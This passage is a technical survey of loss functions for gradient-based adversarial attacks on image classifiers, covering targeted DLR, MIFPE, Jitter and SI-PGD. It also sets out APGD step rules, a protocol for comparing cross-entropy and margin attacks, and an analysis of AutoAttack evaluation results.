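$$\text{Targeted-DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}.$$

The denominator has to change because the original one, $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$, fails when the true class has the largest logit and the target has the third largest. The numerator $z_y - z_t$ would then equal the denominator, so the loss would be −1 with zero gradient, and the attack couldn't make progress. Averaging the third and fourth largest logits avoids this, but the model must have at least four classes. The new loss still doesn't change when the logits are shifted or rescaled.

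Its gradient, with $D$ for the denominator, is

$$\frac{1}{D}\,\nabla_x (z_t - z_y) + \frac{z_y - z_t}{D^2}\,\nabla_x D.$$

For a correctly classified picture, the total weight on the true class's logit is $\left(\tfrac12(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}) - z_t\right)/D^2$, which is positive if the target's logit is below the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. An attack on a low-ranked target therefore starts by raising the true class's logit, and begins to lower it only after the target's logit has risen above that average. A low-ranked target can also give a loss well below −1, so the range from −1 to 0 no longer holds.

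AutoAttack runs the targeted loss against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. On a ten-class problem, this covers every wrong class. The targeted loss usually gives a tighter bound than the untargeted loss, but it takes much longer to run.

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) measured this on a CIFAR-10 network at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, running 100 steps of APGD on a single GPU.

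| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 70.28% | 272 s |
| DLR, untargeted | 68.23% | 276 s |
| First gradient from cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| DLR, targeted | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

Starting with cross-entropy closed more than half the gap between untargeted and targeted DLR with almost no extra computation. A further version, in which a few early steps move the input away from the tenth-ranked class, lowered accuracy to 67.44%.

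Anyone who copies this should recompute the starting loss with DLR before continuing. Cross-entropy is always positive, while DLR is negative until the attack succeeds. If APGD compares a starting loss from cross-entropy with later DLR losses, it will treat the starting point as the best one found and return there each time it reduces its step size. If that happened in these experiments, the extra restarts may account for some of the gain.

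### Cross-entropy with rescaled logits

The simplest repair is to divide every logit by a fixed temperature $\tau$. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(z/\tau) = \frac{1-p_y^{\tau}}{\tau} \sum_{i\ne y} w_i^{\tau}\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y), \qquad w_i^{\tau} = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j\ne y} e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $p_y^{\tau}$ is the true class's probability after the division. As the three-class example showed, too low a temperature saturates the softmax and too high a one spreads the weight evenly over the wrong classes, so $\tau$ should be close to a typical margin.

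With a fixed temperature, the loss still changes when the logits are rescaled, though not when the same constant is added to all of them, so the tester has to choose a new temperature for each model.

For some models, scaling the logits up rather than down makes the attack stronger. Schwinn and colleagues studied a CIFAR-10 network by Jin and Rinard whose logits are all close to zero. APGD with plain cross-entropy left its accuracy at 52.34%. Rescaling the logits to a fixed range lowered this to 18.29%.

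**MIFPE.** One temperature rarely suits every picture, so Yu and Xu turned the per-picture rescaling from their experiments into a loss. Named for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", it is

$$\mathrm{MIFPE} = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)},$$

with $T$ around 1. Its gradient is the one above with $\tau = \Delta/T$. The loss doesn't depend on shift or scale. On the three-class example, it puts 62% of the weight on the runner-up and raises the colour value at every scale.

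The code must treat $\Delta$ as a constant when it differentiates. Otherwise the rescaled margin of a correctly classified picture is always $T$, and following the gradient can't reduce it. With two classes, the gradient is exactly zero.

Even with this precaution, the value of the MIFPE loss does not reliably show whether an attack is making progress. At $T = 1$, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.46. If the attack changes them to 3.5, 3 and 1, the margin drops from 2 to 0.5, but the loss also falls, to 0.32. An attack that ranks points by their loss, as APGD does, should therefore rank them by the logit margin and use MIFPE only to choose the direction of each step. Yu and Xu ran both attacks with MIFPE on one network, and plain PGD did slightly better, leaving a robust accuracy of 40.06% compared with 40.49% for APGD.

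In their main comparison, they ran PGD once with each loss for 100 steps, using momentum and a shrinking step size. These are the robust accuracies, in per cent, for five of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks they tested.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 |
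| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 |
| Robustness library | 51.56 | 52.07 | 52.81 | 49.84 |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 |

MIFPE gave the lowest accuracy on all 19. Its accuracy was 0.9 to 39 points lower than with cross-entropy, 0.01 to 2.2 points lower than with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 0.5 to 5 points lower than with DLR.

**T-MIFPE.** Yu's 2025 successor to this loss replaces $T = 1$ with the scale that makes Yu's error bound smallest:

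$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\, B\,(B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}, \qquad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{(1)})\, e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}.$$

This formula is for an untargeted attack that hasn't yet succeeded. Since $c = t^*/\Delta$ appears on the right-hand side, the code has to solve the equation numerically.

T-MIFPE's gain over MIFPE was very small on CIFAR-10 and disappeared on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two ImageNet networks kept accuracies of 30.08% and 25.72% under T-MIFPE, compared with 30.06% and 25.64% under MIFPE. The schedule for shrinking the steps mattered more. With the different schedule used in the earlier study, MIFPE lowered the same two networks' accuracies to 29.60% and 25.40%.

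Yu also compares these losses with GAMA-PGD, which uses differences between softmax probabilities. A margin computed from probabilities saturates just as cross-entropy does. GAMA-PGD beat T-MIFPE on both ImageNet networks, but left the neural level sets network at 79.69% accuracy.

**Normalised output.** Schwinn and colleagues divide the logits by their largest absolute value, multiply by 10 and apply the softmax. Their loss, called Jitter, is the Euclidean distance between the resulting probabilities $\hat z$ and the correct answer $Y$, which is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Without the noise that they also add to the probabilities, the loss and its gradient are

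$$L = \lVert \hat z - Y \rVert_2, \qquad \nabla_x L = \frac{1}{L}\sum_k (\hat z_k - Y_k)\,\nabla_x \hat z_k.$$

The rescaled logits differ by at most 20, so the exponentials can't underflow in single precision. Multiplying the original logits by a positive constant doesn't change the rescaled logits, but adding a constant does. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the rescaled margin is 5. Adding 100 to all three reduces the margin to 0.19, even though the classifier's answers stay the same. Subtracting the mean logit before rescaling would fix this.

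With 100 steps of APGD at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, Jitter gave the lowest accuracy on all 19 CIFAR-10 networks in the study. It beat the best of cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner and DLR by a median of about half a percentage point, and by 13.8 points on Jin and Rinard's network. On that network, rescaling accounted for 34 points of the improvement over cross-entropy, and noise accounted for another 11. The comparison slightly favours Jitter because Schwinn and colleagues tuned the amount of noise for each network.

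**Angles.** Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, replace each logit with an angle. A network's last layer normally computes $z_k = W_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ holds the features from the layer before. Their attack, SI-PGD, uses

$$L = -\log \mathrm{softmax}(s\cos\theta)_y, \quad \cos\theta_k = \frac{W_k\cdot h}{\lVert W_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}, \quad \nabla_x L = s\sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x(\cos\theta_i - \cos\theta_y),$$

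with $s = 15$ and $p_i$ for the resulting probabilities. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the angles.

Xu and colleagues' proof that the gradient can't vanish leaves out the factor $s$. With $s = 15$ the margin can reach 30, which is too small to cause underflow but large enough for the gradient's true-class entry to round to zero. The loss also ignores the bias $b_k$ and the length of $W_k$, so the class with the largest cosine isn't always the class the network predicts.

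In 20-step attacks on seven defended CIFAR-10 networks, SI-PGD reduced accuracy by 1.9 to 4.2 points more than cross-entropy, 1.9 to 3.3 more than DLR and 0.2 to 1.2 more than Carlini-Wagner. On a network trained with a method called GAT, however, Carlini-Wagner reduced accuracy by 1.4 points more than SI-PGD. SI-PGD can be used only when the last layer is linear and the tester can read its weights, and its advantage is rarely large enough to justify the extra work.

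### Does it matter how many logits the loss uses?

The Carlini-Wagner loss uses two logits and untargeted DLR uses three, which lets them avoid the exponential. Yu and Xu object that ignoring the other logits discards useful information. They note that both losses did worse than plain cross-entropy on some networks, including the last two in the table of MIFPE results.

To test the idea, they varied how many logits contributed to a cross-entropy attack on a network trained with TRADES. To keep the top $n$ logits, they scaled all the logits up until the next one was 103.28 below the largest. The exponentials of that logit and all lower ones then underflowed in single precision. They ran 100 steps for each $n$ from 3 to 10. The attack grew stronger as $n$ increased, but only by about one percentage point in total.

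This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of logits, because keeping fewer of them requires a larger scale. If the logits are equally spaced, keeping three puts the runner-up about 34 below the true class. The third class then has about $10^{-15}$ of the runner-up's weight, so it has almost no effect on the gradient. The margin is also far above 16.6, so the true-class entry of the gradient rounds to zero. Keeping nine logits reduces the margin to about 11, where that entry no longer rounds to zero. This may be why the attack improved, and the extra logits may have contributed almost nothing.

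The other wrong classes do seem to help the attack choose a direction. The better evidence for this is the comparison between MIFPE and the Carlini-Wagner loss, since both had usable gradients and the same number of steps. MIFPE did better by about two points on the networks where Carlini-Wagner did worse than cross-entropy. Jin and Rinard's network also supports this, because APGD reduced its accuracy to 47.78% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and to 18.29% with rescaled cross-entropy. Poor scaling doesn't explain the weaker Carlini-Wagner result, because the signs of that loss's gradient don't depend on scale.

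Giving the other logits more weight isn't always better, however. Yu and Xu's attack weakened when $T$ fell well below 1, which spreads the weight more evenly. The other logits probably help mainly by showing which class is easiest to reach, which isn't always the runner-up on the original picture.

A targeted attack can find the easiest class to reach by trying each one in turn. On the TRADES, Robustness library and fast adversarial training networks, Croce and Hein's nine targeted DLR runs reduced accuracy to 53.10%, 49.32% and 43.22%. A single MIFPE run came within about half a percentage point of each figure. The number of logits in the loss therefore matters most when the tester can run the attack only once.

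### Which loss to use

The table assumes sign steps and about 100 steps per run.

| Classes | Typical margin | Budget | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | any | Carlini-Wagner |
| 3 | any | one run | MIFPE with $T = 1$ |
| 3 | any | two runs | $z_t - z_y$, aimed at each wrong class in turn |
| 4 to 10 | up to 16.6 | one run | MIFPE with $T = 1$ |
| 4 to 10 | above 16.6 | one run | MIFPE or Carlini-Wagner |
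| 4 to 10 | any | up to nine runs | targeted DLR, aimed at every wrong class |
| more than 10 | any | one run | MIFPE with $T = 1$ |
| more than 10 | any | nine runs | targeted DLR, aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes |

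## Running cross-entropy and margin attacks on equal terms

A cross-entropy attack and a margin attack can give different robust accuracies for reasons unrelated to the loss. One may take more steps, start from luckier random points or be better implemented. The difference is evidence about the loss only if the tester changed nothing else.

### What to hold fixed

The simplest way to compare cross-entropy and margin attacks on equal terms is to use one attack program for both runs and change only the loss function, because different programs for the same attack often give different results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors, as well as inconsistent results between versions of the same attack. It measures computation by counting forward and backward passes through the network, since step counts are a poor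 measure when some attacks restart or tune their own settings internally. If two PGD or APGD runs differ only in the loss, however, equal steps and restarts mean equal passes.

The number of steps can matter more than the loss. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks with PGD. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers under 10 steps and 8.4% under 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 points from the same change. On ViT-B/16, comparing a 10-step cross-entropy attack with a 200-step margin attack could therefore show a 50-point gap caused entirely by the number of steps.

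Both attacks should use exactly the same limit $\varepsilon$. Some papers give $\varepsilon$ as 0.031 and others as 8/255 (about 0.0314), and results for the two values belong in separate tables. Both attacks should also use the same random starting points and the same images, including those with a zero gradient. Huang and colleagues exclude these images because their measure divides by the size of the gradient, but a test for saturation needs them.

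Using the same pictures also makes the gap more precise, because only the pictures on which the attacks disagree contribute to it. If the margin attack alone breaks $b$ of $n$ pictures and the cross-entropy attack alone breaks $c$, the gap and its approximate standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran PGD with cross-entropy and a Carlini-Wagner attack for 500 steps each on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Only the cross-entropy attack broke 1.84% of the pictures, and only the Carlini-Wagner attack broke another 1.57%. The gap of 0.27 percentage points is too small to rank the two losses, because its standard error on the 10,000 test pictures is 0.18 points. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error would be 0.58 points.

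The same study shows why a tester should check the margin attack as well. When the Euclidean length of the change was limited, the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate was 94.27% at a limit of 2.0 and 94.74% at 3.0, while PGD with cross-entropy reached 99.99%. A properly working attack would also have approached 100%, so the Carlini-Wagner attack was getting stuck, and its Euclidean results are not a fair test of the margin loss.

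### How APGD chooses its steps

PGD's fixed step size is awkward in a comparison, because the best value for one loss may be a bad one for the other. APGD removes the choice. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, Croce and Hein define it as follows:

1. Start at a random permitted point with a step size $\eta$ of $2\varepsilon$. The first step takes every colour value with a non-zero derivative to the edge of its range.
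2. At each later step, compute an ordinary PGD step $u$, then mix in some of the previous movement (momentum):

$$u^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^k)\right), \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + 0.75\,(u^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\right).$$

3. Remember the point with the highest loss so far.
4. Stop at preset checkpoints to review the step size. In a run of 100 steps, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
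5. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size alone and the best loss hasn't improved since.
6. After halving, return to the point with the highest loss and continue from there.

The long first stages explore the permitted region, and the short later ones refine the best point found. The second condition in step 5 detects when an attack is cycling, with many small rises in the loss and a few large falls. Since the constants are fixed, the tester chooses only the number of steps.

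All these rules compare loss values, so they stop working above a margin of 16.6, where the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in single precision. If the attack can't bring the margin below that level, no step raises the loss, and the first condition for halving holds at every checkpoint. APGD then halves its step and returns to its starting point eight times. The last 20 of the 100 steps form four short runs from that point, with steps of $\varepsilon/16$ or less, and none of these runs can move a colour value by more than $0.44\varepsilon$.

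Between margins of 16.6 and 103.3, this makes APGD less effective than plain PGD. The wrong-class part of the gradient stays nonzero in that range, so PGD can keep following it, while APGD repeatedly discards its progress. APGD probably did this on one of the ballot classifiers.

Even when no values have rounded to zero, two APGD runs with different losses rarely use the same sequence of step sizes, because APGD halves the step size based on the progress of the loss being maximized. A tester who wants to compare only the gradients should therefore repeat both runs using PGD with a fixed step size.

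The point with the highest loss also isn't always an adversarial example. Liu and colleagues tested three adversarially trained networks and found between 173 and 215 images on which a given rival attack succeeded but PGD with cross-entropy failed. PGD's failed attempts had a higher average loss than the rival's successful ones. The attack program should therefore check the predicted class at every step and keep the first misclassified image, whatever its loss.

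### A control that removes only the rounding

A gap between cross-entropy and a margin loss can come from rounding or from a real difference between what the two losses measure. A third loss can separate these causes. It is the logarithm of the odds against the true class, written here as LO:

$$\mathrm{LO} = \log\sum_{i\ne y} e^{z_i} - z_y, \qquad \mathrm{CE} = \log\left(1+e^{\mathrm{LO}}\right).$$

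Cross-entropy rises whenever LO rises, so both losses rank all pictures in the same order. The gradient of LO is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{LO} = \sum_{i\ne y} w_i\,\nabla_x(z_i - z_y),$$

with the same weights $w_i$ as in the cross-entropy gradient but without the factor $1-p_y$ that makes it vanish. In exact arithmetic, PGD and APGD would take identical steps with either loss.

In floating-point arithmetic, the derivative of LO with respect to the true class's logit is always exactly −1, and the largest wrong-class weight can't fall below $1/(K-1)$ for $K$ classes. LO moves the colour value the right way in the earlier three-class example with logits multiplied by 10, where cross-entropy moved it the wrong way. A gap between cross-entropy and LO is therefore due to numerical error, while a gap between LO and the Carlini-Wagner loss comes from the different weights they give to the wrong classes.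 Computing LO takes one call to a library's log-sum-exp function on the wrong-class logits only.

### Three losses on 43 models

Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner and DLR on 43 networks, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. Besides APGD, they ran six versions of PGD, with steps of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$, each with and without momentum. The version with momentum and steps of $\varepsilon/4$ was most often the strongest of the six. The table gives average robust accuracies in per cent. For each loss, the last column gives the largest gap on any one network between APGD with that loss and the best of the three losses.

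| Loss | Best PGD version | APGD | Worst case with APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 | about 85 points |
| Carlini-Wagner | 50.42 | 49.46 | about 27 points |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 | about 5 points |

Switching from PGD to APGD lowered the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points. With APGD, switching from cross-entropy to one of the other losses lowered it by 4.5 to 5.5. (The Carlini-Wagner loss's worst case is larger than the 21 points mentioned earlier because that figure took the best of all seven attacks for each loss.)

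The averages are misleading about the typical network, because the choice between cross-entropy and Carlini-Wagner hardly matters for most of the 43 networks but decides the result for a few. Three networks account for about three quarters of the difference between the two losses. Cross-entropy was stronger on about a third of the networks, usually by less than a point.

APGD beat all six versions of PGD on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with Carlini-Wagner and 35 with DLR. Where it lost, PGD with a very large fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ usually won. Croce and Hein suspect that the defences on these networks distort the loss so badly that something close to a random search works better than following the gradient carefully. On one such network, attacking with cross-entropy left an accuracy of 62.03% with APGD and 57.31% with fixed steps of $2\varepsilon$.

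### What targeted runs add

Targeted runs, usually against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, can find a class that is easier to reach than the runner-up.

Croce and Hein measured how much targeting helps attacks that use the DLR loss. On 24 CIFAR-10 networks at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, targeted runs always gave lower accuracy than the untargeted attack. The median drop was 2.75 points, but the drop exceeded 5 points on seven networks, and the largest was 12.5. On MNIST, the targeted runs were weaker on six of nine networks, by up to 1.4 points.

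This comparison isn't quite on equal terms, because it compares nine runs of 100 steps with five. Some of the 12-point improvement may come from the extra 400 steps alone, although extra restarts usually bring a smaller gain.

Nine targets don't cost nine times as much as one run if the program stops attacking a picture once it has broken it. If the first target breaks nearly every picture that any target can break, the cost relative to one untargeted run is about

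$$1 + 8\,\frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

For the smaller CIFAR-10 network that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested, this gives a ratio of 6.8, and the measured ratio was 7.0. On a model with almost no robustness, all nine targets together take little more computation than one.

### The ordinary gap between the losses

Al-Najjar and Jelasity also tested their hybrid attack, which takes its first gradient from cross-entropy and the rest from DLR, on larger networks and other datasets. The networks in the table are all WideResNets (a family of convolutional networks) that other researchers had adversarially trained. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, TinyImageNet has 200, and SVHN consists of photographed house-number digits. Each untargeted attack ran for 100 steps at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The cells give robust accuracy in per cent and run time in seconds on one GPU.

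| Data, layers | Cross-entropy | DLR | Hybrid | Targeted DLR | Cross-entropy minus targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28 | 70.28 (272) | 68.23 (276) | 67.67 (276) | 67.29 (1,938) | 2.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 70 | 73.48 (1,370) | 71.61 (1,374) | 71.01 (1,371) | 70.73 (9,897) | 2.75 |
| CIFAR-100, 28 | 44.06 (213) | 39.59 (216) | 39.00 (215) | 38.81 (1,241) | 5.25 |
| CIFAR-100, 70 | 48.12 (1,106) | 43.92 (1,103) | 43.14 (1,103) | 42.70 (6,343) | 5.42 |
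| SVHN, 28 | 68.27 (732) | 66.21 (739) | 65.11 (739) | 64.02 (4,965) | 4.25 |
| TinyImageNet, 28 | 37.43 (648) | 32.52 (647) | 31.44 (648) | 31.28 (3,294) | 6.15 |

The hybrid beat untargeted DLR on every network without taking noticeably longer. The improved version, which takes a few early steps away from the tenth-ranked class, came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on every network except SVHN, where it was 0.7 points short.

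The hybrid's success could partly be an artefact of extra returns to the starting point, if APGD compared the first cross-entropy loss with later DLR losses. The reverse hybrid, which takes its first gradient from DLR and the rest from cross-entropy, can't have this problem, because the later losses are all higher than the first. It still beat plain cross-entropy on all six networks, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. So at least some of the gain probably comes from the different first step.

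The last column shows the size of gap to expect from a well-trained robust model. Cross-entropy attacks overstated robust accuracy by about 3 to 6 points on networks with no apparent reason to suspect gradient masking. Most of that gap remained when cross-entropy was compared with untargeted DLR, which ran for the same number of steps. The exception was SVHN, where targeting accounted for about half of the gap.

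Comparing how many pictures each attack breaks helps show whether cross-entropy has usable gradients. On these six networks, cross-entropy broke between 82% and 88% as many pictures as the targeted attack. On the neural level sets network, whose cross-entropy gradients are almost all zero, it broke about 6% as many as the Carlini-Wagner loss. An attack that breaks almost as many pictures as a stronger one has a usable gradient on most pictures. A small group of saturated pictures could still account for part of a three-point gap, so the tester also needs to count the zero gradients.

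Results for other robust models fit the same pattern. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 29 of the best models on RobustBench. For 27 of them, APGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy 1.7 to 5.5 points higher than AutoAttack did. For the other two, both labelled "Mixing", the gaps were 6.5 and 8.9 points.

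Untargeted DLR doesn't always reveal the gap. On 8 of the 11 ImageNet models in that study, PGD with DLR was slightly weaker than PGD with cross-entropy, so a tester who ran only those two attacks would have concluded that cross-entropy was strong enough. One run of PGD with MIFPE, the cross-entropy loss with rescaled logits, came within about half a point of AutoAttack on the same 27 models.

Xie and colleagues recommend their own loss, the largest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability. It beat cross-entropy, DLR and Carlini-Wagner on all 29 models, but it shouldn't replace the margin loss in this comparison because a margin between probabilities also saturates.

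The training method also affects the gap between the two losses. Liu and colleagues attacked networks of the same design with 500 steps of each loss. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training, the success rates were 56.55% for cross-entropy and 56.28% for Carlini-Wagner. On a network trained with MART, a variant that gives extra weight to misclassified images, the rates were 48.47% and 53.70%. So a five-point gap can be normal for one training method and unusual for another.

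### A protocol

The following test works for any classifier whose logits and gradients the tester can compute.

1. Choose at least 1,000 test pictures, or the whole test set if time allows. Fix $\varepsilon$, the valid range of colour values, the number format and the random seeds.
2. Plot the logit margins and count the zero gradients.
3. Run APGD with cross-entropy for 100 steps and five restarts.
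4. Repeat step 3 with LO. If this lowers the accuracy by clearly more than the standard error, rounding has weakened the cross-entropy attack.
5. Repeat step 3 with the Carlini-Wagner loss and, if there are at least three classes, with MIFPE, using the logit margin to rank points. A further fall comes from the choice of loss, because neither LO nor these losses saturate.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 using PGD with fixed steps of $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$. If the order of the losses changes with the step size, don't attribute the gap to the loss alone.
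7. Run targeted DLR against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, with 100 steps each. For three classes, use $z_t - z_y$ against each wrong class. For two classes, skip this step.
8. Double the number of steps for every loss until the accuracies stop falling. Then run each attack at an $\varepsilon$ so large that accuracy should be zero.
9. Pass every saved adversarial picture through the model again. Check that the model misclassifies it, that it is within $\varepsilon$ of the original and that all its colour values are valid.

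A tester who is short of time can cut the restarts from five to one, but has to do so for every loss.

The figure to report is the accuracy in the worst case for each picture. Let $s_{ia}$ be 1 if the model still classifies picture $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a s_{ia}.$$

A picture counts as broken if any one attack succeeds, and pictures the model misclassified from the start count as 0. The resulting accuracy can't be higher than that under the strongest single attack, and it is often lower because different attacks break different pictures. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack broke 56.55% of the pictures and the Carlini-Wagner attack 56.28%, but together they broke 58.12%.

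Adding more attacks soon stops lowering measured accuracy by much. Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks on ten CIFAR-10 models. On nine of them, accuracy under the combined attacks was at most 0.18 points below accuracy under AutoAttack. On the tenth, the "Mixing" model, it was 0.99 points lower.

An evaluation should report accuracy under each loss alongside the combined accuracy, with the number of steps and restarts used for each. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the cross-entropy attack worked or the margin attacks caused the entire drop in accuracy.

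## Reading the results of the AutoAttack evaluation

The main evidence on how often cross-entropy and margin attacks disagree comes from Croce and Hein's 2020 AutoAttack evaluation. They tested 49 deterministic classifiers, 43 trained to resist changes bounded in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and six trained to resist changes bounded in the $\ell_2$ norm. They also report nine results for classifiers with a random component. They used the original weights when these were available and otherwise retrained the networks from their designers' code.

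### The four attacks

| Attack | Budget per picture | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | one run of 100 steps | a quick first pass, and the best results on randomised classifiers |
| APGD, targeted DLR | nine targets, 100 steps each | a gradient that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits |
| FAB, targeted | nine targets, 100 steps each | a search for the smallest change that crosses a boundary |
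| Square Attack | one run of 5,000 queries | a search that uses no gradients |

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) treats the boundary between the true class and a target class $t$ as flat near the current picture. On that assumption, the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary is

$$\frac{|z_y - z_t|}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_y - z_t) \rVert_1},$$

and FAB steps towards the boundary by about that much. Multiplying the logits by a constant cancels out, and there is no softmax, so a saturated softmax can't stop FAB any more than it can stop DLR. Square Attack changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the classifier's output scores.

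AutoAttack scores each picture by its worst case over the four attacks. To save time, the software runs each attack only on the pictures that survived the earlier ones. Croce and Hein also report each attack in a separate column, so a reader can see which loss failed.

### How far the published figures were off

AutoAttack's accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of the 49 deterministic classifiers. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. The one exception is a network by Qin and co-authors, who had reported 52.81% after 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack gave 52.84% with far less computation. (The paper's introduction says "all except two", but that count is for a cheaper version of the attack.)

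The next table counts the classifiers on which each attack, run on its own, beat the published figure. The last column gives each attack's largest shortfall against the best single attack on the same classifier.

| Attack | Beat the published figure | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 30 of 49 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
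| Square Attack | 16 of 49 | 89 points |

These counts come from adding up the individual results. The paper's own text gives 21 for cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack, and 70 points as Square Attack's largest shortfall. The 70-point figure excludes an ensemble in the appendix, which had 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack and 0.01% under targeted DLR.

The count of 30 means that, for most of these classifiers, a single ordinary run with cross-entropy was enough to show that the published figure was too high. The designers' attacks had therefore usually failed for some reason other than the loss, such as too few steps or a badly chosen step size.

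### Splitting the error in two

Let $R$ be the accuracy the designers reported, $C$ the accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, and $A$ the accuracy under all four attacks. Then

$$R - A = (R - C) + (C - A).$$

The first part is the error that a competent cross-entropy attack would have corrected, and it is negative if the designers' own attack was stronger. The second part is what the cross-entropy attack missed and the other attacks found.

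The table shows this for seven networks. Six classify CIFAR-10 images and one classifies MNIST images. The limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.031 for the neural level sets network, 0.02 for the ensemble, 0.3 for the MNIST network and 8/255 for the other four.

| Network | Cross-entropy ($C$) | Targeted DLR | Square | All four ($A$) | Reported ($R$) | $R-C$ | $C-A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and co-authors | 44.75 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 | 2.29 | 0.71 |
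| Ensemble, Pang and co-authors | 0.18 | 0.01 | 88.55 | 0.00 | 30.4 | 30.22 | 0.18 |
| Mustafa and co-authors | 8.16 | 1.13 | 33.91 | 0.28 | 32.32 | 24.16 | 7.88 |
| Neural level sets | 79.67 | 41.16 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 | −36.50 | 39.45 |
| Max-Mahalanobis | 89.48 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 | −58.08 | 89.48 |
| Max-Mahalanobis with adversarial training | 57.07 | 43.50 | 49.73 | 43.48 | 55.0 | −2.07 | 13.59 |
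| Taghanaki and co-authors (MNIST) | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 64.25 | 33.75 | 30.50 |

The first row shows the typical pattern for a network with usable gradients. Cross-entropy and targeted DLR agree to within half a point, Square Attack is clearly weaker than both, and the published figure is a few points too high because it came from an older, weaker attack. This network is so well studied that testing a new attack on it reveals little about the attack's quality. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) noted that the best and second-best attacks on record for it differed by 0.03 points.

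The next two rows show a different kind of failure. Both published figures were more than 30 points too high, but cross-entropy finds almost all of the adversarial examples that the original evaluations missed, so its gradient is usable. Of the eight classifiers with errors above 30 points, five had a lower accuracy under cross-entropy alone than the published figure. The ensemble's row also shows that a good result against Square Attack is weak evidence of robustness by itself, since the true accuracy was zero.

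### Neural level sets, where the designers had found the problem

Atzmon and co-authors had already reported the weakness behind the 38-point difference between the cross-entropy and DLR columns, so the difference doesn't discredit their paper. In *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019), they say they discovered the weakness to margin attacks while revising the paper, and then added those attacks to their results. They report that this network's accuracy was 79.74% under PGD with cross-entropy and 43.17% under PGD with a margin loss. AutoAttack lowered the second figure by only 2.95 points, slightly less than it lowered the figure for the network of Mądry and co-authors.

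The paper's own table also includes a smaller CIFAR-10 network trained with the same method, for which the two losses gave 38.45% and 38.54%. On MNIST the difference was about two percentage points. The training method doesn't always mask the gradient, so a tester has to check each network separately.

Atzmon and co-authors attribute the weakness to large gradients at the decision boundary. That fits fairly well with what later testers found, because a steep function produces large logits a short distance from the boundary. Here the margins are in the thousands, and dividing the logits fixes the cross-entropy attack, which is separate evidence of saturation.

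### What went wrong on the Max-Mahalanobis network

The evidence for the same explanation is less clear with the Max-Mahalanobis network, whose gap of 89 points is the largest in the evaluation.

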